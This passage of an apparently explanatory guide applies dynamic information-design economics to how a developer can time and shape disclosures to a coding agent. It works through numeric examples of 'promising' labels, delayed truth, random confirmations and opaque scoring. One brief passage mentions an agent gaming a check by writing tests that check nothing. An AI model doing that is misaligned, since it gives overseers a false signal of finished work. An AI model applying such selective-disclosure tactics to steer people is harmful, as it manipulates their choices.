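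Now suppose only one job in ten is easy. If the agent learns the difficulty immediately, it does the easy jobs, and the average falls to 1/10 × 4 = 0.4 hours. If it never learns the difficulty, it declines every job, because working 4 hours would bring 1/10 × 10 − 4 = −3 points. Telling it the truth at hour 4 also fails, because it expects 1/10 × 6 + 9/10 × (−2) = −1.2 points and never starts.

The developer can get the agent to start by adding an opening message that labels every easy job and one in three hard jobs "promising", and the rest "hard". In a batch of 100 jobs, 10 easy ones and 30 hard ones are labelled promising. One promising job in four is therefore easy, which is exactly the share the agent needs to start if it will learn the truth at hour 4. It starts all 40, finishes the easy ones at hour 4 and continues the hard ones to hour 12. Averaged over all 100 jobs, the agent works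 (10 × 4 + 30 × 12) / 100 = 4.0 hours per job.

The opening message would achieve much less if the agent never learned whether it had finished. The agent would then need at least 40 percent of the labelled jobs to be easy, so the developer could include only 15 hard ones. It would work 4 hours on each labelled job and then stop, leaving all 15 hard ones unfinished. No opening message alone can get a hard job finished in this example, because an agent that expects to work 12 hours for 10 points will always prefer to decline.

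| Policy, one job in ten easy | Average hours per job | Jobs finished, of 100 | Agent's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate disclosure | 0.4 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth at hour 4 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening message only | 1.0 | 10 | 0 |
| Opening message, then truth at hour 4 | 4.0 | 40 | 0 |

The developer gains 30 finished jobs that immediate disclosure would have left undone, but the agent ends up with fewer points. In every 100 jobs, the agent earns 10 × 6 = 60 points on the easy ones and loses 30 × 2 = 60 on the hard ones, so it breaks even on average. With immediate disclosure, it would have kept the 60 points.

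The agent loses a net 2 points on each hard job it finishes. Finishing is still the right choice at hour 4, because stopping then would lose it 4 points. The policy harms the agent less when half the jobs are easy, because the agent still earns an average of 2 points per job, compared with 3 under immediate disclosure.

If the agent's cost reflects a real computing bill, someone pays 12 points for each hard job that earns the agent 10. The policy then makes sense only if a finished repair is worth more to the developer than the agent's reward for it.

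### What discounting changes

Discounting alone can make a hard task not worth starting. Koh and colleagues give an example in which an easy task takes 1 unit of time, a hard one takes 2, and the reward is 2.5. The effort cost c is 1 per unit of time, and the discount rate r is also 1. Without discounting, a hard task would cost the agent 2 and earn it 2.5, so the agent would need no persuasion. With discounting, the reward from a hard task is worth 2.5 × e^(−2) ≈ 0.34 at the start, while the effort costs 1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.86. The agent would lose about 0.53 on a hard task but gain about 0.29 on an easy one.

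Discounting also shortens the stretch of work that the agent will accept once it knows the truth. From the payoff formula, it finishes a hard task only if the time remaining is at most

(1/r) × ln(1 + R/c),

which in this example is ln 3.5, or about 1.25. The developer therefore has to withhold the truth until time 0.75. Without discounting, the agent would accept 2.5 units of remaining work.

In this example, one task in five is easy. Under the best policy, the developer announces at the start that the task is hard in about 70 cases out of 100, and the agent gives up on those. The other 30 cases are 20 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, so the agent expects a length of about 4/3. At time 0.75 it learns the truth. If the task is hard, the expected length jumps to 2, which is the moving goalpost in Ely and Szydlowski's title. The agent still finishes these 10 hard tasks.

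The developer in the example is slightly more patient than the agent, with a discount rate of 0.8. It values 1 unit of work at 0.55 and 2 units at 0.80, so the second unit adds less than half as much as the first. The developer still prefers the agent to finish hard tasks, because the agent's gains on easy tasks have to cover its losses on hard ones, and the agent loses less by completing a hard task (0.53) than by abandoning it after 1 unit (0.63).

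A developer who is far less patient than the agent would rather have a little work done on many tasks right away, so they would do better to let the agent start nearly every task and tell it soon afterwards which ones are hard. The agent would then drop every hard task almost as soon as it had begun, so this approach would be useless to a developer who wants finished repairs.

### The most that information can achieve

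de Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, derive a limit that holds whatever the agent learns and whenever it learns it. They use a two-period version of Ely and Szydlowski's model. Each round of effort costs c, an easy task needs one round, a hard task needs two, and the reward R lies between c and 2c.

An agent that works both rounds earns R − 2c, which is negative whether the task is easy or hard. A rational agent can still work both rounds if it starts in the hope that the task is easy and then learns that it is hard. An observer who saw only its actions might wrongly conclude that it had made a mistake, since it would have done better by never starting.

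This cannot happen too often. Let q be the share of tasks on which the agent works both rounds, and suppose it works one round on the rest. If it never started any task, it would save 2c − R on each of the first group and give up at most R − c on each of the others. Never starting is therefore the better plan if

q × (2c − R) > (1 − q) × (R − c),

which simplifies to q > (R − c)/c. No rational agent would accept a policy that led to more double rounds than this, so (R − c)/c is an upper limit. A developer can reach the limit if exactly that share of tasks is hard, by staying silent at first and telling the truth after one round. With a reward of 1.5c, information can get the agent to work both rounds on half of the tasks. With a reward of 1.9c, it can do so on 90 percent.

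The same comparison applies to the jobs of 4 and 12 hours. The agent gains at most 6 points on a job it leaves at hour 4 and loses 2 on one it works on until hour 12, so it can work 12 hours on at most three jobs in four. At that limit, it averages ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 12 = 10 hours per job. No disclosure policy can get this agent to average more than that, because the points it loses by working would then exceed the largest reward it could earn.

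De Oliveira and Lamba's limit allows for any base rate, as if the developer could choose the mix of tasks as well as the messages. A developer with a given queue often can't reach that limit. When one job in ten is easy, the easy jobs bring the agent 60 points per 100 jobs, and each hard job it finishes uses up 2 of those points. The agent can therefore finish at most 30 hard jobs per 100, so no policy can beat the average of 4.0 hours.

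When half the jobs are easy, the developer can push the average working time above 8 hours, but the extra time is wasted on easy jobs that are already finished. At hour 4, the developer could say "keep going" on every hard job and on one easy job in four. One in five of the jobs with this message would already be finished. An agent that stopped then would expect 1/5 × 10 = 2 points. If it worked to hour 12, it would also get 10 − 8 = 2 points, so it would be just willing to continue. The average would rise to 3/8 × 4 + 5/8 × 12 = 9 hours.

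The later disclosure works this way in Ely and Szydlowski's model when easy tasks are common, because their developer values time worked for its own sake. The agent spends the whole ninth hour on repairs that are already complete. A developer who wants finished jobs should tell the truth at hour 4.

Withholding information from an agent has a further cost if the developer can also set the agent's pay. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025) studied an agent whose performance is measured on an all-or-nothing basis. Hiding information from this agent increases its effort but makes it more expensive to motivate, and the added expense grows over time. The best scheme therefore gives the agent no feedback for a while, then full information. The agent stops working as soon as it meets the performance threshold.

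A developer can also use the upper limit to find errors in its assumptions about an agent. If the agent worked to hour 12 on 90 percent of the jobs, it could not be weighing a reward of 10 points against a loss of 1 point an hour. Either the developer has misjudged these values or the agent does not decide in this way. De Oliveira and Lamba caution that this test needs many cases in which agents receive independent information. If every agent faced the same task and saw the same hopeful signal followed by the same bad news, they could all rationally work past the limit.

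### Computing a policy

The calculation below uses the reward R, the cost c of an hour's work, the durations E and H of easy and hard tasks, and the share p of tasks that are easy. It leaves out discounting and assumes that the agent knows the reward; *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (2021) covers the case of an uncertain reward. Figures in brackets come from the example in which one task in ten is easy.

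1. Divide R by c to get L, the longest job the agent will start when it knows the length (10 hours). With a learned agent, a developer can measure L directly by stating the true sizes of various jobs and recording which ones the agent takes on and finishes.

2. Check that delay can help. If H is no more than L, tell the truth at once, since the agent will do the hard tasks anyway. If E is L or more, even the easy tasks leave the agent with nothing to set against its losses on hard ones. If H − E is more than L, a hard task will still be too long to finish at the point where an easy one would be complete. (Here H − E is 8 hours, so delay can help.)

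3. Choose a time for the truth between H − L and E (hour 2 to hour 4). A time close to E is safer if L is uncertain.

4. Find the smallest share of easy tasks at which the agent will start without an opening message. This is (H − L)/(H − E) (2/8, or one in four).

5. If p is at least that share, say nothing at the start and tell the truth at the chosen time.

6. If p is smaller, give every easy task and a fraction f of the hard ones the same opening message, where f = p(L − E) / ((1 − p)(H − L)) (0.6/1.8, or one hard job in three). Tell the agent at once that the remaining tasks are hard. For the tasks with the opening message, tell the truth at the chosen time.

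7. Compare the results with immediate disclosure, under which the average is pE hours (0.4). With the opening message it is pE + (1 − p)fH (4.0). If step 5 applies, use the same formula with f equal to 1.

8. Reduce f to allow for errors in the estimates. At the calculated value the agent is indifferent between starting and declining, so a small mistake can undo the policy. If L were really 9.5 hours, the agent would expect to lose on the promising jobs and would decline all 40, leaving the developer worse off than under immediate disclosure. If the developer labelled only one hard job in six as promising, the agent would finish 25 jobs in 100 instead of 40, but it would accept the policy as long as L was at least 8.8 hours.

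## Deciding what to reveal about reward and progress

A coding agent can sometimes see how much work a job needs, for instance from a type checker's list of errors, without knowing whether finishing it will be rewarded. The developer may know that a reviewer is waiting to credit the repair, or that the project will soon delete the code and nobody will score it. Moving the goalposts does not help here, because an agent that learns late that a job will go unrewarded has no reason to continue. An agent that learns late that a job is long may still finish it, because less work remains.

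In *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards*, the economist Chang Liu works out when a developer should reveal the reward at the start rather than later. The results apply to a rational agent that knows the disclosure policy.

### One message or a delay

In Liu's model, the reward for a task is either high (H) or low (L). The developer knows which, but the agent knows only μ, the chance that the reward is high. Work costs the agent c per hour, the agent discounts the future at rate r, and once it stops it cannot return. The task finishes at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour, so it takes 1/λ hours on average. The developer benefits only if the agent is still working when the task finishes. Both can see when that happens, so the developer can't keep the agent working afterward.

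An agent that works until completion on a task with reward q expects to gain

v(q) = (λq − c) / (r + λ).

This is positive for the high reward and negative for the low one, so an agent that knew the reward would take only the high-reward tasks. If λ is the same for both kinds of task, an agent that has worked for five hours has the same expected time left as one that has just started. The agent therefore learns nothing about the reward from how long it has worked.

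The developer could send a single message at the start, as in the repair queue with its "looks easy" label. Every high-paying task gets the encouraging message, and so does a fraction f of the low-paying ones, where

f = μ v(H) / ((1 − μ) × (−v(L))).

At this value the agent expects to break even, so it is just willing to start. Liu proves that no other single message does better.

Alternatively, the developer could wait until a set time to reveal the reward. The agent then drops the low-reward tasks and carries on with the rest. With a later disclosure, the agent does more work on the low-reward tasks but is less willing to start. The longest workable delay is the one at which an agent that knows the policy expects the reward to just make up for its effort.

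### A 6-hour task that pays 10 or nothing

In an invented example, a developer has 60 tasks that each take 6 hours. Half are good and earn the agent 10 points each, and half are bad and earn it nothing. The agent loses 1 point per hour of work and does not discount future points.

If the developer reveals nothing, the agent expects ½ × 10 − 6 = −1 point from finishing a task and declines every task. If the developer reveals the reward at the start, the agent does the 30 good tasks and averages 3 hours per task.

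With a one-shot message, the developer labels all the good tasks and two-thirds of the bad ones "good". Of the 50 tasks with that label, 30 yield 10 points each. The agent therefore expects 30/50 × 10 = 6 points from each labeled task, which is just enough to justify 6 hours of work. It finishes all 50, averaging 50 × 6 / 60 = 5.0 hours per task across all 60 tasks.

If the agent learns at hour 4 whether a task is good or bad, it gains 10 − 6 = 4 points on a good task and loses 4 on a bad one. It breaks even on average, so it is willing to start every task. It works 6 hours on each of the 30 good tasks and 4 hours on each of the 30 bad ones, which again averages 5.0 hours per task.

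| Policy | Average hours per task | Tasks finished, of 60 | Agent's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Immediate disclosure | 3.0 | 30 | 2 |
| One-shot message | 5.0 | 50 | 0 |
| Truth at hour 4 | 5.0 | 30 | 0 |

No policy can get a rational agent to work more than 5.0 hours per task on average, because the 60 tasks are worth 300 points in total and the agent will not work more than 300 hours to earn them.

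The two best policies spread those 300 hours differently. After the one-shot message, the agent works on 50 tasks in each of the six hours. If it instead learns the truth at hour 4, it works on 60 tasks in each of the first four hours and 30 in each of the last two. The delay therefore shifts work earlier, with 240 hours done by the end of hour 4, compared with 200 under the one-shot message.

### Why patience decides between them

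A developer who values early work more than late work will prefer the delay. But the delay also brings the agent's effort forward, and an agent that discounts the future gives more weight to early effort than to late effort. The table shows both effects in the 6-hour example, at a discount rate of 5 percent per hour. The entries are average hours per task, with later hours counting for less if the developer discounts.

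| Who discounts the future | One-shot message | Longest workable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Developer only | 4.32 | 4.40 |
| Agent only | 4.29 | 4.18 |
| Both equally | 3.70 | 3.70 |

When the agent discounts future rewards but the developer doesn't, the reward at the end of a good task is worth less to the agent at the start. The developer can then either call at most 43 percent of bad tasks "good" or tell the agent the truth by about hour 2.4.

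Liu proves that if λ is the same for both kinds of task, disclosure over time beats the one-shot message exactly when the developer is less patient than the agent. In that case, the best policy is to wait as long as is workable and then reveal the whole truth. If the developer is at least as patient as the agent, the one-shot message is best, even compared with policies that spread many disclosures over time.

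The proof compares the developer's and the agent's attitudes to uncertainty about when the agent will stop. On a bad task, the one-shot message is a gamble in which the agent either never starts or works until completion. The delay fixes the stopping time in advance. Each extra hour the agent is prepared to stay adds less to the developer's payoff than the one before, so the developer prefers a fixed time to a gamble with the same average. Each extra hour also adds less to the agent's expected loss on a bad task, so the agent prefers the gamble. The side with the higher discount rate has the stronger preference, which determines the best policy.

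Economists usually assume that the party designing the policy is the more patient one. Liu gives the counterexample of a research lab head who faces a promotion review while a newly hired researcher has years ahead. A developer with a release date next week may be in a similar position.

The rule depends on a task being equally likely to finish in every hour of work. Suppose the tasks in the example took 6 hours on average but could end at any moment. The developer could then withhold the truth for 6 × ln 3, or about 6.6 hours, and the agent would complete two in three bad tasks before learning it. Both policies would finish 50 tasks. If every task takes exactly 6 hours, the agent drops each bad task two hours before the end, so the delay finishes only 30. A developer who wants to get repairs of a known length finished should therefore use the one-shot message, however impatient they are.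 The delay is better suited to searches that might succeed at any moment, such as trying to reproduce a rare crash.

### When silence makes the agent pessimistic

An agent can become discouraged even if it is told nothing. If high-reward tasks tend to finish sooner than low-reward ones, each hour without success makes a low reward more likely. An agent that investigates bug reports may face this situation if it can confirm a genuine bug faster than it can rule out a false report.

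Suppose 80 of 120 tasks are good, pay 8 points and take 4 hours on average. The other 40 are bad, pay nothing and take 8 hours on average. Both kinds can end at any moment, and an hour of work again costs the agent 1 point. The odds that a task is good start at 2 to 1, and after t hours without completion Bayes' rule reduces them to

2 × e^(−t/8).

The odds are even after 8 × ln 2, or about 5.5, hours. The agent then expects to earn ½ × ¼ × 8 = 1 point from another hour, which equals the hour's cost, so it quits. By then it has finished 60 good tasks and 20 bad ones, so it abandons 20 tasks that would have earned points.

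The developer can prevent this by revealing the reward just as the agent is about to give up. The agent then finishes the remaining 20 good tasks and drops the bad ones, so both sides are better off than if the developer had said nothing. The developer can also wait longer, because the agent will keep working until about hour 11 if it expects to learn the reward.

| Policy | Average hours per task | Tasks finished, of 120 | Agent's total points |
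|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate disclosure | 2.7 | 80 | 320 |
| Silence | 3.3 | 80 | 80 |
| Truth at hour 5.5 | 4.0 | 100 | 160 |
| Truth at hour 11 | 4.7 | 110 | 80 |

Liu shows that disclosure over time always helps a developer whose agent grows pessimistic when told nothing, however patient the two sides are, though patience affects which form of disclosure works best. An impatient developer does best with a single late disclosure, like the one at hour 11. A patient developer should wait until the agent is about to quit and then reveal bad tasks at random moments.

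The random disclosures cancel the agent's growing pessimism. In the example, good tasks finish at a rate of 1/4 per hour and bad ones at 1/8. If the developer also reveals bad tasks at a rate of 1/8, they are finished or revealed at a combined rate of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, the same rate at which good tasks finish. An agent that is still working and has received no disclosure therefore has no reason to change its belief. If the agent is too pessimistic to start, the developer must first send a message that raises its belief to the level at which it will work.

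If high-reward tasks take longer than low-reward ones, an agent that has not yet finished instead comes to think a high reward is more likely. The developer then needs to delay disclosure only if the developer is less patient than the agent, as before.

The most doubtful assumption about learned agents is that they work harder when they expect a larger reward. In the tests described earlier, wording about reward seemed to matter mainly when it changed what counted as success. The argument from pessimism also depends on agents revising their estimate of the reward over time.

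### Information as payment

In Liu's model, information matters because it changes the agent's estimate of the reward for its current task. A developer can also use useful information to reward an agent for work it has already done. *Contracting over persistent information* (Zhao, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2024) studies a developer who wants the agent to choose a particular action as often as possible over an endless series of rounds. The developer observes every choice and can reward or punish the agent only by deciding what to reveal next.

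Their numerical example applies to a coding agent if we rename the actions. The developer wants the agent to write tests in every round. The agent would rather repair code, using method A or method B, but doesn't know which one suits the project. The probability that B does is one in three.

| Agent's choice | Points per round if A suits the project | Points per round if B suits the project |
|---|---|---|
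| Repair by method A | 1 | 0 |
| Repair by method B | 0 | 2 |
| Write tests | ½ | ½ |

If the agent doesn't know which repair method is right, either one earns it 2/3 of a point on average, so it never writes tests. If the developer tells it the right method at the start, it always uses that method and still never writes tests. To get tests written, the developer has to make the information conditional on what the agent has done.

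Suppose the developer promises to name the right method after T rounds of tests, and to say nothing ever again if the agent skips a round. An agent that knows the right method earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 points a round on average. Both sides count each round as half as important as the one before. The agent accepts the deal if

½ × (1 − (½)^T) + 4/3 × (½)^T ≥ 2/3,

which simplifies to (½)^T ≥ 1/5. Two rounds of tests satisfy this and three do not. Because early rounds count for more, two rounds give the developer 3/4 of the most it could get.

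The developer can raise its payoff slightly, to 4/5, by naming the right method with probability 1/4 after each round of tests. The agent would accept the equivalent of about 2.3 rounds, and naming the method at a random date lets the developer use the fraction of a round that a fixed date leaves unused.

Zhao and colleagues show that an even better policy takes account of what the agent gives up by writing tests. The agent loses 1½ points a round if method B is right, but only ½ if method A is. The best policy is to reveal nothing in the first round and after that to sometimes announce that B is right. Each time no announcement comes, the agent becomes more confident that A is right. It then expects to lose less by writing tests, so less information is enough to get it to write them.

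Under the best policy, disclosure stops when the agent either believes that the developer's preferred action is also its own best choice, and so needs no further incentive, or knows the truth, so the developer has no information left to offer as a reward. In the example, writing tests is never the agent's best choice, so disclosure can end only when the agent knows the right method. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhao, Mezzetti and colleagues (2020) also say that a more patient agent learns the truth later.

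A developer runs out of information to disclose more slowly if the facts keep changing, for instance if graders revise their criteria from week to week. Ball (2023), in *Dynamic Information Provision*, finds that the best policy in such a setting is to report the current state after a delay that shrinks over time and eventually disappears. The sender keeps some influence even once the receiver is fully up to date.

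These policies all require the developer to keep a promise over many rounds. In *Paying with information*, Kaya (2023) examines a start-up founder who cannot commit to a long-term plan for gathering information about the project. The founder must retain a worker with promises of future pay and new information. In one of the two possible outcomes, learning is immediate, so a gradual release of information is not guaranteed.

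Offering hints in exchange for effort assumes that an agent will give up something now to learn something useful later, which may not hold for a learned agent. An agent that starts each job with no memory of the last one cannot benefit from a reward that arrives in the next job. Within a long job the arrangement could work, because a hint about the right repair method is useful in later steps. The developer also has trouble observing what the agent does. A program can confirm that the agent wrote tests, but to get the hint, the agent may write tests that check nothing.

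### Designing rewards and feedback together

So far the developer could not change the agent's reward. A developer who also sets the reward has to decide how to combine it with information. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025) solve this problem in *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard* for a developer whose only signal of the agent's work is pass or fail.

The agent secretly decides at each moment whether to work. The longer it has worked, the more likely it is to have succeeded. Success can happen only once, and only the developer sees it. The developer bases the reward on when the success came, but cannot fine the agent for failing. The developer pays at the end, because paying earlier would reveal the success.

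The developer in the basic model values hours of work for their own sake and treats success only as evidence of effort. This would fit a coding project where passing a small set of hidden tests is a rough sign of quality and the developer wants the agent to keep checking its work after the tests pass. If the developer only wants a pass, any further hours are worthless, and the developer gains nothing by not telling the agent that it has passed.

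Let f(t) be the rate at which successes arrive after t hours of work, as seen from the start, and F(t) the chance that one has arrived by then. The working version, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2024), gives the smallest rewards that keep the agent working until a final time T. If it learns of its success at once and can stop, the reward is

c × (1 − F(T)) / f(T).

If it never hears anything and must work until T regardless, the reward is

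c / f(T).

The uninformed agent needs a larger reward because it may already have succeeded. At time T, there is a chance F(T) that another hour can earn it nothing, and the reward has to be large enough to make up for this. An informed agent that is still working knows it has not yet succeeded, so every hour gives it a chance of the reward. It also knows that succeeding will spare it further work, which makes success more attractive for the same reward. The developer can therefore offer the informed agent a smaller reward, and Ely and colleagues call this reduction an information rebate.

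If the developer raises the reward for success late in a silent period, it has to raise the earlier rewards too. Otherwise, if a success at hour 5 earned more than one at hour 2, the agent could gain by pausing now and succeeding later. An extra hour of silence late in the job therefore increases the reward for every hour before it. Silence at the start affects few earlier hours, so the best scheme puts the silence first.

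An invented example shows how much the order matters. Each hour of work gives the developer 1 point and takes 0.2 points from the agent. Until the agent succeeds, success arrives at a constant rate of 1/4 per hour, and the deadline is too distant to affect the result.

| Scheme | Reward for success | Expected hours | Expected pay | Developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information throughout | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
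| Silence for 6.4 hours, then stop | 4.0 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Silence for 5.5 hours, then full information | 3.2, falling to 0.8 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Even at its best length, total silence gains the developer almost nothing over full information, because the extra pay costs nearly as much as the extra hours are worth. In the combined scheme, three agents in four succeed during the silent phase and stop as soon as it ends. The others continue for the smaller reward, and each stops when it succeeds. The developer gets slightly more work than under total silence and pays less for it.

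Ely and colleagues find that two phases remain best if the agent can sometimes discover a success directly, or if it becomes more productive with practice. If the agent can succeed many times and checking its work is costly enough, the developer does better by checking less and using repeated silent phases than by disclosing everything.

A learned agent probably does not treat a reward promised in its prompt as compensation for effort. The calculations assume that it weighs a small chance of earning 3.2 points against 0.2 points of effort, and that it would pause if succeeding later would earn it more. A developer who controls the agent's training could include the rewards in its training score, but one who can only write a message can't be sure that doubling the promised reward has any effect. The scheme also keeps agents working after they succeed, which some coding agents already do without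 any incentive.

### Keeping the scoring rule vague

A developer may have a different reason to hide how it calculates the reward. An agent that knows the scoring rule can focus entirely on whatever raises its score with the least effort. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, describe how law schools responded to a published ranking formula, for example by cutting the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores. They ask whether keeping the formula's weights uncertain would reduce such gaming.

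In a model by Ederer and colleagues, an agent divides its effort between two tasks, and only the agent knows which one it finds easier. The developer wants a balance of both. If the reward is a known weighted sum of the results, no choice of weights gets both types of agent to work on both tasks. Offering a menu of reward schemes does not solve the problem either. Ederer and colleagues therefore consider a developer who announces two sets of weights, one favouring each task, and commits to choosing between them at random. The agent must divide its effort before it knows which set will apply.

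In an invented example of this uncertainty, an agent has 10 hours to divide between fixing bugs and writing tests. It scores 1.1 points per hour of fixing bugs and 1 point per hour of writing tests. Only one of the two scores will count, and a coin toss after the work decides which.

An agent that cares only about its expected score spends all 10 hours on bugs, because each hour there adds ½ × 1.1 = 0.55 to that score, compared with 0.50 for testing. It would do the same if the developer openly gave each score a weight of one half, so the coin toss doesn't affect how it divides its time.

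A risk-averse agent accepts a lower average score for less uncertainty. Suppose its satisfaction is the square root of its score. If it spends all 10 hours on bugs, it gets either 11 points or nothing, which is worth the same to it as a certain 2.75 points. It does best by spending 5.2 hours on bugs and 4.8 on tests, which is worth about 5.25 points. The agent splits its time to reduce the risk from the coin toss, so an agent that doesn't mind the risk has no reason to do so.

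The developer must also pay a risk-averse agent more to accept the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open rule is better if the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if its risk aversion is too weak to make it work on both tasks, or if the developer gains too little from balanced effort. Uncertain weights are better if, for example, the agent only slightly prefers one task, or if it is very risk-averse and the results measure its effort accurately.

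The assumption that the agent is risk-averse is doubtful. Training commonly rewards an agent for a higher average score, which gives it no reason to prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 10 or nothing. If a trained agent does balance its work between two tasks after reading that the grading will be random, it may have taken the notice as an instruction to do both. A plain request to do both might work just as well.

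A developer can also get an agent to balance its time between tasks without relying on uncertainty, by changing the scoring formula. If the score is the sum of the square roots of the two results, even an agent that maximises its average score will divide its time 5.2 to 4.8, because a second hour on the same task adds less than the first. Ederer and colleagues set aside such formulas partly because people find them hard to understand and partly because the best one is hard to work out. People's difficulty in understanding them matters less when programs do both the work and the scoring.

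## Checking the policy against an agent that anticipates it

The policies so far all keep something from the agent, at least for a while, but the agent in the models already knows the policy. The models therefore cover the case a developer may expect, where a capable agent sees through the policy. In *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022), the developer commits to a policy and announces it to the agent before the first step. The rational agents in Ely and Szydlowski's model and in Liu's also know what the developer will disclose and when, and they still work.

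In the queue where half the jobs need 4 hours and half need 12, for example, an agent that knows it will be told at hour 4 whether a job is easy or hard still starts every job, because its gains on the easy ones outweigh its losses on the hard ones. Anticipation alone does not remove the developer's gain. It can even help, because an agent that expects to be told will start when only one job in four is easy, compared with two in five if the developer says nothing.

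The policy can still fail if the developer is free to depart from it, or if the agent has other ways to learn about the job.

### A developer who is free to change the message

When only one job in ten is easy, the developer labels every easy job and one hard job in three "promising". Like the earlier "looks easy" label, this works only if the developer commits to the rule. If the developer is free to put the label on every job, a rational agent ignores it, and the average falls from 4.0 hours per job to 0.

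Switching to immediate disclosure doesn't help an unbound developer, because the agent has no more reason to believe "easy" than "promising". The developer would need proof that a job is easy, such as a short patch that human engineers have already tested. With such proof for the easy jobs, it could get 0.4 hours per job, the same as under immediate disclosure. It still could not mix 30 hard jobs in with the 10 easy ones, since nothing would stop it from adding the other 60 hard jobs.

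*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) studies this situation, in which every message must be true but the sender chooses it after seeing the facts. Such a sender has to do what is best for it in each case. It cannot commit to accepting a worse result in some cases to make its messages believable in others. The "promising" label requires that commitment, because the developer has to accept that the agent will never start the 60 hard jobs it openly calls hard.

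Commitment also matters at hour 4. Suppose half the jobs are easy and the developer profits from every hour worked. Without commitment, the developer would claim "hard" at hour 4 on every job, including the finished ones. The agent would learn nothing from the claim and would see an even chance that it had finished. Stopping would be worth ½ × 10 = 5 points and working on to hour 12 would be worth 10 − 8 = 2, so the agent would stop. Average working time would fall from 8 hours to 4, and the agent would abandon every hard job.

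The agent can protect itself and the policy if it can verify completion. With a test suite that the developer can't tamper with, it can check at hour 4 whether the repair works, and the average returns to 8 hours. This check doesn't help with the opening label, because the agent can't test the finished repair before starting work.

A developer who wants only finished repairs has no motive to lie at hour 4. The developer gains nothing from extra hours on a finished job, and telling the truth about a hard job keeps the agent working. An agent that knows the developer's goal can believe the message without a binding promise. The same developer would still be tempted to call every job promising at the start.

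This analysis applies to rational agents that reason about the developer's motives. A learned agent that trusts whatever it reads might keep working for an unbound developer, at least until it learned otherwise over many jobs.

### Releasing the news before the temptation builds up

A developer who cannot send false messages may still want to revise the plan. Of the 40 promising jobs, 10 are easy and 30 are hard. By hour 4 the agent has already put in its effort, so instead of telling the truth as promised, the developer could switch to a new rule and say "keep going" on all 30 hard jobs and, on average, 7.5 of the 10 easy ones, which are already finished. An agent that heard "keep going" under this rule would put the chance that it had finished at one in five and would carry on. But an agent that foresaw the change would expect to lose 1.5 points per job and would never start.

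*Attention Capture* (2022) studies how to hold a decision maker's attention for as long as possible. It proves that the designer always has a best policy that it will never want to revise. One example starts with a policy of saying nothing until a set time and then disclosing everything. The paper reworks this policy so that the decision maker is indifferent between continuing and stopping but stays just as long. Koh and colleagues also report that when the agent decides when to stop, a developer can achieve the same results whether or not it can commit in advance to keeping its policy.

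The promising jobs show how such a policy works. Instead of waiting until hour 4, the developer confirms easy jobs as easy at random moments during the first 2 hours. It sets the pace so that after t hours the chance that an unconfirmed job is easy is

p = (2 − t)/8.

This is 1/4 at the start, 1/8 at hour 1 and 0 at hour 2. Of the 10 easy jobs, the developer confirms about 6 in the first hour and the rest in the second.

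At hour t, an easy job will bring the agent another 6 + t points after the cost of the remaining work, and a hard one will bring t − 2. An agent with an unconfirmed job therefore expects

p × (6 + t) + (1 − p) × (t − 2) = 8p + t − 2 = 0,

so it is always just willing to continue. It also always expects 10 more hours of work for 10 points. No new rule could get more work out of it, so the developer has no reason to change the plan. The average is 4.0 hours per job, as before.

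With this protection, the agent is close to quitting throughout the first 2 hours, so a small error in the developer's estimate of the agent's costs would make the policy fail. The developer must also send each confirmation with the announced probability. It would gain 8 hours of work by leaving an easy job unconfirmed, so the rule has to be built into software that the developer cannot override for individual jobs.

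A sender with less commitment than this can sometimes do nearly as well. *Persuading while Learning* (2024) describes a result by Che, Kim and Mierendorff for a setting where producing and absorbing information are both costly. As those costs shrink, a sender without commitment can come close to the outcome it would get with commitment. *Dynamic Information Design* (2020) reports that communication over time makes messages more informative even in cheap talk, where nothing binds the sender.

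### When the agent can find out for itself

The developer controls only its own messages. If half the jobs are easy and the agent discovers the size of a job at hour 1, it will finish the easy jobs and quit the hard ones, because a hard job still needs 11 hours of work for 10 points. On average, it then works ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5 hours, compared with 8 under the policy, and earns ½ × 6 + ½ × (−1) = 2.5 points instead of 2.

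The discovery does no harm if it comes after hour 2, when fewer than 10 hours of a hard job are left.

| What happens, half the jobs easy | Average hours per job | Jobs finished, of 100 | Agent's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tells the truth at hour 4 | 8 | 100 | 2 |
| The developer is free to claim "hard" at hour 4 | 4 | 50 | 1 |
| The agent discovers the size at hour 1 | 2.5 | 50 | 2.5 |
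| The agent discovers the size at hour 3 | 8 | 100 | 2 |

The developer does not have to hide the size perfectly. An agent that knew the size from the start would earn 3 points per job, only 1 more than it earns under the policy. An agent that doesn't know the size will therefore investigate first only if that takes less than an hour. If the investigation also advances the repair, as reading the code often does, the limit rises to 2 hours, because the agent loses less time by investigating.

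Most inspections give only a clue about how hard a job is. Suppose half the jobs are easy, and the agent gets a clue before it starts that is equally reliable for easy and hard jobs. The agent will begin any job that has at least a 1/4 chance of being easy, so the clue changes its decision only if it is right more than 75 percent of the time. At hour 1 the agent will continue if the chance is at least 1/8, so a clue that arrives then must be right more than 87.5 percent of the time to make it quit.

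The "promising" label has no such margin, because it already lowers the agent's estimate of the chance that a job is easy to exactly 1/4. Suppose the agent has a clue that is right only 60 percent of the time. Of the 40 jobs labeled promising, 4 easy and 18 hard ones will look hard to the agent, and it will decline all 22. The average falls from 4.0 hours per job to (6 × 4 + 12 × 12)/100 = 1.7. A developer who knows about the clue should put the label on 20 hard jobs instead of 30. The agent will then start even the jobs that look hard, and the average will recover to (10 × 4 + 20 × 12)/100 = 2.8 hours.

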